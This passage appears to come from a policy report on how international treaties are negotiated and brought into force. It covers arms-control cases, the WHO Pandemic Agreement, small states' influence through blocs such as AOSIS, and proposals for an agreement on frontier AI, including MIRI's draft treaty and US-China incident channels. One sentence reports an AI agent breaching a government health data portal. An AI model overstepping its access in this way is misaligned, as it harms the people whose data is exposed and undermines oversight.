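Britain, China and Russia insisted on this clause because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Without it, some of the nuclear powers might not have accepted the text. The clause reassured states that feared being the only ones to restrain themselves, but it also let any of the 44 hold up the rest.

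Signing the treaty has had some practical effect even though it is not in force. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026), which already runs the treaty's monitoring system. Until the treaty enters into force, signatories also have a duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

### Starting without the objectors

Governments can also leave the blocked forum before they have a text. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricted landmines by consensus but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and the states that wanted a ban finished it in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked there for an exception for the Korean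 peninsula, among other changes. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, the weapons convention's parties failed to agree to start negotiations, and three months later Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. They completed a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Even these willing governments had to compromise to keep American allies in the treaty, so they let parties join military operations with states that still used the weapons.

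The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began in December 2016, when the General Assembly voted by majority to set up a conference. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it, as did nearly all of their allies. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the text.

| Treaty | Adoption | Condition for entry into force | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1996 | 158–3, 5 abstentions | 44 named states | No |
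| Landmines, 1997 | Without a vote | Any 40 states | 1999 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Without a vote | Any 30 states | 2010 |
| Arms trade, 2013 | 154–3, 23 abstentions | Any 50 states | 2014 |
| Nuclear prohibition, 2017 | 122–1, 1 abstention | Any 50 states | 2021 |

All four treaties that accepted ratifications from any state are in force, and each took less than four years to get there. But China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The arms trade treaty has attracted somewhat more support from them. China abstained in 2013, as did Russia, but joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

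### Do prohibition treaties change what outsiders do?

Campaigners argue that a ban makes a weapon shameful and changes the behavior even of states that haven't joined it. Landmines are their best case. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 it promised to follow the mine ban treaty's main rules everywhere except on the Korean peninsula. Legal international trade in these mines nearly disappeared. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them, citing the political climate and falling orders.

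The timing weakens the argument that the Ottawa treaty changed American policy. The United States last used large numbers of mines in a war six years before the treaty, and Congress stopped exports in 1992. The public campaign that produced the treaty probably also influenced American policy directly, so it is hard to say how much the treaty added.

This restraint also weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has used antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions extensively in the war, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all near Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty. A ban may therefore fail to keep even its own parties once they feel threatened.

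There is even less evidence on nuclear weapons. Supporters of the prohibition treaty point to banks and pension funds that refuse to invest in companies making the weapons, and argue that stigma takes decades to work. But no nuclear-armed state has given up its weapons because of the treaty. The test ban's record looks better. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, but only North Korea is known to have tested between 1999 and 2024. However, the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had all finished their test series by the summer of 1996, so the treaty recorded a decision they had already taken, though it may have helped them keep to it.

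These bans seem to have influenced outsiders most where the weapon mattered little to them and they had a substitute. A government that sees a technology as central to its power has much more reason to ignore others' disapproval.

### Letting objectors opt out

The other states can let the blocking state join the treaty without accepting a particular rule, rather than leave it out. How many states end up bound by that rule then depends a good deal on what happens if a government does nothing. Amendments to the World Health Organization (WHO)'s health regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so governments that are indifferent or too busy are bound too. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, and the others went ahead. An opt-in leaves out governments that do nothing, so fewer states usually take part.

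How much an opt-out weakens a rule depends on who uses it. The rule still works for everyone else if ten small consumers of a product exempt themselves, but it may have almost nothing left to regulate if the main producer does. An exception can have the same effect, even if it isn't called an opt-out. For instance, Cordano's paper on plastics includes an option that lets countries take any measures they consider necessary for national security. Each government would judge this for itself, so the other parties could hardly show that it had misused the clause.

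### Deferring the hard part: the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members chose the fifth option in 2025. After three years of talks they had agreed on 35 articles but not on the exchange that mattered most to many of them. Under the proposed exchange, countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. The World Health Assembly therefore adopted the main text and left the exchange to an annex.

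Slovakia insisted on a committee vote on the WHO Pandemic Agreement. In that vote, 124 countries were in favour, none were against, 11 abstained and 46 were absent, according to Third World Network's *Pandemic Agreement Adopted by Vote; All Eyes on PABS Annex* (2025). Since abstentions did not count, 83 votes would have been enough. The plenary then adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

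A framework convention can enter into force while states are still arguing over its protocols, but the Pandemic Agreement's annex is an integral part of it, so no state can sign until the Assembly adopts the annex. After that, the agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly* (2025). Slovakia complained only at the end that the text was "legally incomplete", but it was right that the agreement could not take effect without the annex.

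Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In July, developed countries were still asking for anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries feared that no one could then make the companies using their data share the products. A ninth round ended on 13 November without an annex, though members reported significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, says that three more rounds will follow between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the target is now the Assembly of May 2027. One of the accord's architects has warned against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic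 Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

A separate protocol would have let the 35 agreed articles take effect much sooner, but it would have removed the developing countries' main source of leverage. Richer states could have ratified the parts they wanted, such as better preparation and prevention, without ever settling the terms for sharing vaccines. India told the Assembly that the soul of the agreement lay in the annex. Tying the articles to the annex preserved the developing countries' leverage, but as a result the agreement is still not in force eighteen months after its adoption.

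### What would work for AI?

Adopting an agreement on advanced AI by vote would be easier than making it work. The General Assembly could set up a conference that can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, and states without AI companies would easily outnumber those with them. But a limit on training the most advanced models would not bind the countries where the leading developers work unless those countries ratified the agreement.

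Willing states would still have some influence over those developers. They could require any company that sells AI services in their markets to meet the treaty's standards, and a company might accept one set of rules for dozens of countries rather than leave them all. If the group included the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, it could also put conditions on exports. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted its parties' trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that had not joined.

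Market rules would apply to a model only when a company sold it abroad, which may be long after training, and would never apply to a model that a company or government used only at home. If the coalition's rules hurt American companies, Washington might well respond as it did at the IMO, with threats against individual governments. A small country that depends on the United States for trade or security would find such threats hard to ignore. The coalition would therefore need members large enough to resist and willing to protect the others.

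An AI treaty's effect on norms among states that stay outside it is harder to predict. The landmine campaign could show photographs of people maimed by mines, and armies could replace the weapons at modest cost. A training run in a distant data centre has no comparable victims, and governments see advanced AI as important to both their economies and their armed forces. Advanced AI is closer in these respects to nuclear weapons, for which the evidence that a ban changes outsiders' conduct is weakest. A serious accident could change this by making the danger visible.

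An opt-out for limits on training would probably exempt the very states the limits were meant to bind. Deferring the limits would do less harm. States could first agree to report serious incidents, name a contact point and exchange safety research, and leave thresholds and inspection to a later protocol. To avoid the pandemic negotiators' problem, they would have to let the first agreement enter into force without waiting for the protocol. But governments with no AI industry might then give their support to a worldwide text before getting what they wanted in return, such as access to the technology or a part in verification.

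Negotiators would need to give the condition for entry into force as much attention as the limits themselves. If the treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, either could delay it indefinitely, but if it required ratification by any 50 states, it could enter into force without either. As a compromise, negotiators might require ratification by states that together host at least 55 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI, which would give a veto to any country with more than 45 per cent.

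The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how such a threshold can also give a veto to a state with a smaller share. The protocol required ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, decided not to ratify. Russia accounted for 17 of the remaining 64 percentage points, so the protocol could not enter into force without it. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, seven years after the protocol was adopted.

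AI negotiators could confine this risk to the limits on training. The general duties could take effect once a fixed number of states, whichever they were, had ratified the agreement, and the limits only once the countries hosting most of the relevant computing capacity had joined. The hosts would know that the limits would bind their rivals at the same time. If one host refused to join, the limits would be delayed, but the other parties could still report incidents and build up the institutions they would later need.

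## How can a small delegation influence the text?

If an AI treaty's entry into force depended on computing capacity, a state with no large data centres would have no say in whether the treaty took effect. It would have to protect its interests earlier, while delegations were still drafting the text. Every state has the same right to speak at that stage, but some send dozens of people and others send two.

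### What two or three people cannot do

The UN Charter allows each state five representatives in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's rules let a state add five alternates and as many advisers as it needs. As a result, some governments send hundreds of people and others a handful, according to *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?* (Vlcek, 2023), which examines delegations from 1993 to 2016. The Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items and sub-items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, or 67 for each member of a five-person delegation.

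The United States and Russia generally sent the most people, but Sweden, Finland, Norway, Switzerland, Nigeria and Bangladesh also sent large delegations. China sent far fewer people after 2008 than before. Vlcek found that delegations grow with a country's capacity and with its interest in particular subjects, such as human rights or security. So a small delegation is partly a choice, at least for governments that have more diplomats to send.

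Delegations to climate conferences also vary widely in size. By Carbon Brief's count, Brazil registered 479 people for the 2021 Glasgow conference, more than any other country. Such totals exaggerate differences in negotiating strength, because large delegations include politicians, business people and guests who never work on the text. Klock and Castro (2022) nevertheless treat delegation size as a key indicator of how unequally states can take part in environmental negotiations.

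A small delegation's most obvious handicap is that meetings overlap. A delegate who spends the afternoon in the group on finance may learn only that evening that the group on definitions has deleted a phrase her government needed. Late documents make this worse. When a new draft arrives the evening before a session, a large delegation can divide it among ten readers and send the difficult articles to specialists at home. A delegate working alone has to read all of it, and may have nobody in the capital who can answer questions about it.

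Language is a further obstacle. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six languages, but small drafting groups mostly work in English without interpreters. A delegate may have to argue about the difference between "shall ensure" and "shall seek to ensure" in her third language, against native speakers. The chair may also not invite her to the drafting group.

Diana Panke, a political scientist who has studied small states in the General Assembly, told uni'wissen (2013), the magazine of the University of Freiburg, that the tension between formal equality and real inequality there was "immense". Taking part in many negotiations requires staff, who cost money. Her later work, which Vlcek cites, found that states differ significantly in how actively they can take part and how much they influence the result. But she found that small states can make up for some of this because they can act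 faster and more flexibly than large ones.

### Choosing a subject and staying with it

A mission of four people cannot cover the whole UN agenda, so it has to pick a few subjects. The Global Observatory considers this a strength, since a small mission can concentrate on one idea and needs fewer approvals from home. Its example is the Arms Trade Treaty, which grew out of a concept and early documents that Costa Rica introduced and coordinated. Whoever writes the first paper decides what the others debate, and writing it takes knowledge and persistence more than a large staff.

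Experience can also make up for a small staff. Large countries typically move their diplomats every two to four years, whereas some small ones keep an ambassador at the UN for decades. Liechtenstein's has served for more than twenty years. According to Lehigh University, the researcher Arias argues that long service gives diplomats personal networks and a command of the issues and procedure. In negotiations on AI, a veteran ambassador would have the contacts and know the procedure but would still need someone to explain the technology.

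*Manoeuvring at the Margins*, by Jones and Deere Birkbeck, draws on the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty small states and concludes that small developing countries can decisively influence trade talks. But negotiators may overrate their own influence, and Steinberg's account of the Uruguay Round suggests the opposite. Both accounts can be right if small states can win particular clauses but cannot refuse a package that the largest markets have agreed on.

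A small state can also chair the talks and so control the draft. Fiji presided over the 2017 UN climate conference, and The Round Table's *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations* uses this example to show that influence need not match size. But Fiji could not host the conference, which met in Bonn. A chair who openly favours her own country also soon loses the trust of the other delegations.

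### Sharing people, advice and rooms

The most common remedy is to negotiate as a bloc. The members meet before each session, agree on a position and divide the drafting groups among themselves. If there are nine groups, a country with three delegates can sit in only three of them. If 37 such countries pool their delegates, they have 111, enough to put twelve in every group.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) works this way. In June 2026, one speaker negotiated the climate passages of a declaration on sea level rise for all 37 states that AOSIS (2026) then counted as members. Blocs can also belong to larger blocs. In talks on development finance in February 2026, AOSIS endorsed Uruguay's statement for the Group of 77 (G77), then added points specific to small islands.

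Members give up some freedom in return. The bloc must settle its own disagreements before it can speak, and it tends to drop whatever the members cannot agree on. The G77, for example, includes both oil exporters and island states that rising seas may submerge.

Outside advisers can supply the knowledge that a bloc lacks. For example, a lawyer can attend the bloc's morning meeting, turn its position into treaty language, and compare the new draft with the old one overnight. A government can usually put the adviser on its own delegation, which gives them access to rooms closed to observers. But advisers, or whoever pays them, may have aims of their own, and a delegate who depends on one adviser may not notice.

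Travel funds address the simpler problem of attendance. The UN climate secretariat, for instance, uses voluntary contributions to pay for delegates from poorer countries. This lets a few more people attend, but it doesn't prepare them, and the money depends on donors each year.

Organisers can also limit the number of meetings held at once. The climate talks aim for no more than six, including informal ones, which is still too many for a delegation of three. A stricter limit makes the talks longer. Suppose nine drafting groups each need ten hours, and meetings run for six hours a day. If all nine groups meet at once, they finish in under two days. If only three can meet at a time, they need five days. If they meet one after another, they need fifteen, and a poor government has to pay for the extra hotel nights.

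Finally, states can reserve seats in a drafting group. In 2022 the parties to the climate convention agreed to set up a fund for loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that countries cannot prevent or adapt to. A committee of 24 people wrote its rules the following year, with two seats for small island states and two for the least developed countries. A state with a reserved seat does not need an invitation but, as at Copenhagen, the other members of its bloc benefit only if they see the drafts in time.

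### The Alliance of Small Island States

AOSIS has used most of these remedies for more than thirty years. Island governments formed it in 1990, shortly before negotiations on the UN climate convention began. Few of them had a lawyer who specialised in the subject. A group of environmental lawyers in London, who later worked as the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, drafted proposals for the islands, explained other governments' texts and sat on some island delegations. Later, the research institute Climate Analytics gave the alliance scientific advice.

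| Subject | What the islands won | What they did not win |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Recognition of their vulnerability in the 1992 convention, and their own seat on the conference's bureau | Any greater formal power over decisions than other parties |
| Emissions | A hearing for the first draft protocol, which they submitted in 1994 | The 20 per cent cut it proposed for industrialised countries by 2005 |
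| Warming | A promise in the Paris Agreement of 2015 to "pursue efforts" to stay within 1.5°C | National targets strict enough to meet it |
| Compensation | A fund for loss and damage | A duty on rich countries to pay into it |

The draft protocol shows the value and the limits of good advice. Trinidad and Tobago submitted it for the alliance before any large emitter had offered a text, so other governments had to respond to it. But the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted three years later, required industrialised countries to cut emissions by only about 5 per cent on average, and only from 2008 to 2012. The lawyers could draft a strict obligation, but they could not offer or threaten anything that would make the United States or Japan accept it.

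The islands had to wait even longer on compensation. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of the alliance, proposed an insurance pool, financed by industrialised countries, for losses from rising seas. The Paris Agreement has an article on loss and damage, but the accompanying decision rules out using it as a basis for liability or compensation. Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund only in 2022, and contributions are voluntary.

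Large emitters generally gave the islands recognition and common goals much more readily than money or strict limits on themselves. The Ideas Letter's *The Equity Trap* similarly complains that the word "equity" in treaty drafts often commits nobody to anything concrete. That complaint is somewhat unfair to the 1.5°C goal, which governments and courts have since used to judge national policies. But 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, although the goal refers to a longer period.

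It is hard to say how much of this the alliance owes to its advisers. The islands also had an obvious moral claim, and by 2015 more than a hundred countries supported the 1.5°C limit. But without the lawyers, the islands could hardly have submitted a complete draft protocol in 1994.

Even an experienced bloc can be absent when a decision is adopted. At the Dubai climate conference in December 2023, the president declared the main decision adopted while the small island states' delegates were still outside agreeing on their position. Samoa's Anne Rasmussen told the plenary that they had not been in the room. The other delegates gave her a long ovation, but the decision stood.

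### Who has taken part in talks on AI?

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted how many countries took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, about 61 per cent of UN members, took part in none. Most of those 118 were developing countries.

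Counting the New Delhi declaration of 2026 would lower that figure, since signatories such as Bhutan, the Gambia and Suriname had joined none of the seven. But a signature doesn't show that a government helped to write the text, so a new count might make participation look broader than it is.

Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022 (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). His Congolese counterpart told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping.

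The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. According to a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue "gives every government an equal seat" (*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

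Sources differ on how many governments took part. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* repeats that number and adds a count of more than 3,000 participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 people, while Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports more than 170 countries and around 4,000 people. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, spoke of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants the day after the meeting, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Some of these figures may count registrations and others attendance. By the UN's figure, at least thirty member states sent no delegation.

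The level of representation also varied. A White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke for the United States, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nevertheless criticise the country's absence and describe it as outside or peripheral to the talks. Other governments sent more than 60 ministers, according to CADE.

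The organisers used some remedies familiar from climate talks. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in April, welcomed the co-chairs' efforts to avoid simultaneous sessions, because many of the group's delegations are small. The group also asked about travel support, which the Assembly's resolution provides for, and whether there would be interpreters. Tammsaar later acknowledged criticism that the meeting could not accommodate every member state, and said the organisers had tried to fund travel for those who could not afford it.

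### What developing countries asked for

In its July statement to the Dialogue, the G77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted permanent support for universities, regulators and other institutions instead of isolated training courses. It also asked for technology transfer, new voluntary sources of finance, and a Dialogue that connects governments with expertise across the UN. During the preparations, the G77 had tied these requests to regulation by arguing that discussions of accountability and oversight would be meaningful only if richer countries also helped to close the technological divide.

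The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, used its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) to ask for mandatory technology transfer, a Global Fund on AI, and national control over training data. It also asked for developing countries to have a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods, which is the request closest to a share in drafting.

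The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to ITU, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). As the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

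- AI could do much for development, provided that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine who can benefit from AI and govern it.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should become more compatible.

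The agreement on human rights looks weaker in the governments' own statements. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in those of the G77, Türkiye or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. The omissions are little evidence of agreement, though they don't amount to opposition. Speaking for a bloc can also limit what a delegation says. Uruguay delivered the G77's statement, which left out human rights, and had to raise them in a separate statement of its own.

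### An equal seat without a text

The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so an equal seat there doesn't give a state a part in drafting one. Aneja and Gupta point out that it also has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. The co-chairs' summary doesn't commit governments either, which is partly why the co-chairs could report agreement on so much after two days.

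Small delegations can still use the Dialogue to prepare for a negotiation by finding allies, questioning the UN's scientific panel and learning what other governments want. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation expects the co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority subjects, which would let Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the UN's smallest members, help shape the wording. But participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the Dialogue's current mandate covers no sessions after that one.

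States without AI expertise would find it harder than the islands did to form a bloc with a clear demand. The islands all faced the same danger and wanted deep cuts in emissions. The more than one hundred states with little AI capacity mainly share a wish for access to the technology, which EJIL: Talk! described as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. Some might support strict limits on the most advanced systems, while others might fear that limits would keep them behind for good. A large bloc would therefore probably offer to support limits in exchange for money and access, and leave their details to others.

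Smaller groups could be more specific. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests coalitions of countries that share computing resources or work on common standards. It also discusses a Costa Rican proposal for basic compatibility between national rules by 2027, which it suggests could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common way to report incidents. A small state could lead this work, as Costa Rica did on the arms trade. If treaty negotiators later needed a definition of a "serious incident", the group would already have one to offer.

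Such a group would need technical advisers as much as lawyers. Independent advisers may be hard to find, because many of the people who best understand how companies train advanced models work for those companies or for the governments that host them. University researchers could provide much of the advice if a common fund paid them and several countries shared it. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a meeting after the Dialogue also suggested a model law for countries without drafting expertise. A model law would help a government carry out a treaty but not write one.

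Small states would do best to ask for advisers, travel money and reserved seats when the talks begin. At that point other states need their support for the mandate and the rules of procedure, and these requests cost little compared with a failed conference. Once a drafting group has produced a text that the main powers accept, a request to enlarge the group looks like an attempt to reopen the deal.

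## Who should write an agreement on the most advanced AI?

A small state can ask for advisers and a reserved seat only if someone is planning a negotiation it could attend. Proposals for an agreement on the most advanced AI differ on who should write it. The United States and China could write the text and bring in other states later, a coalition of willing states could start without those two, or all states could negotiate from the beginning.

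People who disagree about who should write the agreement often want different agreements. Some want a halt because they fear that a company will soon build a system nobody can control, and two governments have jurisdiction over most of the companies that would have to stop. Others fear that a few countries will keep the technology to themselves and write the rules for everyone else, so they care more about representation, money and access to the technology.

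### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the two-power route, with a commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Parties would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, put large clusters of AI chips under monitoring and restrict research that makes models more capable. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for such a treaty.

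Under the draft, all parties would belong to a "coalition", but an Executive Council would run it. The Council's only initial members would be the United States and China, which would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and monitors training. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

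Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers partly because no limit can work unless both countries accept it. They also expect the rules to need frequent revision, which is easier when few governments have to approve a change. Suppose each Council member had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given change, independently of the others. Two members would both accept 81 per cent of such changes, seven would all accept 48 per cent, and twenty would all accept 12 per cent.

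Consensus should also protect the limits, since neither country could loosen them alone, but it would let either country block tighter ones. The draft partly deals with this by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so an American or Chinese objection would still end it.

The Council could grow, but the draft names no candidates. Scher and colleagues expect new members to be states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", and leave the choice to negotiation. Under Article XIV, changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. The United States and China would therefore both have to accept any new member, and they would have good reason to admit few, because each new member would also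 get a veto. They could instead invite a state to the Council's discussions, where it could speak and see sensitive information but have no part in decisions.

The other parties would have some rights. Any of them could accuse another party of a violation, and the accused government would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the complaining state could ask for an inspection, though the Council would have to approve it. All parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. Poorer parties would not have to pay for the system, because only Council members would contribute to the regular budget.

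These rights are weaker than those of non-nuclear states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although two powers also wrote most of that text, in drafts from 1967. An amendment to the NPT binds only the parties that ratify it, whereas a state joining MIRI's agreement would accept in advance any changes the Council later made. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can decide by vote. MIRI's draft also requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs, a power no other inspectors have. A university in Nairobi would need this approval for such a run, but no Kenyan inspector could hold up one in California.

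### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

President Trump and President Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The term "Super Intelligence" reflects Trump's view that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

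The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and it has no mandate to draft anything. Trump also limited what it could cover. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. It also didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical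 staff to the work.

Experts differ on that threshold. Triolo expects notification when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country, whereas Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a database and changed nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

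A channel between two governments also does little for other countries. VOA reports that Australia announced an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel would not oblige the United States to warn Australia about such a breach.

In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China were still setting up their channel on AI. He also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

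When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI was an understanding about its military use, which the public knows about mostly from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. These rules are different, because an air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an operator would break the first but probably not the second.

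The Chinese accounts are more general. Xi called for better communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. The readout gave no details or timeline for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

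Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding is also only partly new, since Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that Trump came home speaking of "joint guardrails" and "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two men met.

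Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two governments would allow. Events since then mostly support him. In three summits the governments have agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military use. None of these requires AI companies to do anything or comes close to the joint drafting that MIRI's proposal would need.

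### The Call for Control

In the week of the Washington summit, a group of other leaders published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The copy on the Finnish president's website is dated 21 September and lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, appear to have launched it. Their names come first, ahead of a roughly alphabetical list of countries, and Stubb's office published a news item about the two leaders' views on AI the same day. Finland's prime minister signed as well. The other signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of:

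- Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
- Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Kenya and South Africa
- Australia and Canada.

Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, though only eight of the EU's 27 member states had signed for themselves. The United States and China had not signed by that date, and neither had France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom or any country in Latin America. The statement remained open to leaders of other countries.

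The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

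The Call uses the cautious word "explore" and contains no deadline, limit on training or decision rule. In the landmine campaign, willing governments wrote the treaty themselves. Støre, Stubb and the others also started as a coalition, but they want the UN's whole membership to consider the institution. A government that supports the Call has therefore not yet chosen between a coalition treaty and a universal one.

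### A coalition that includes both leading powers

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop on AI governance in Seoul, Finke (2026) assumes a different group of founders, made up of China and the 32 members of NATO. These 33 governments would cap the computing power used to train a model and pressure the remaining states to sign.

Finke is mainly interested in how such a cap should end. He surveyed earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. He judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards, in this order of importance:

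1. whether the condition tracks the real level of risk
2. how much freedom it leaves to governments
3. whether everyone can tell that it has been met
4. whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

A fixed expiry date for the cap is easy to verify, but developers could spend the waiting period preparing to train as soon as it passed, whatever the risk. A council of experts might judge the risk better, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent obeying it. Finke therefore recommends keeping the cap in place for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely continue. The parties would then raise the cap in steps once those conditions were met.

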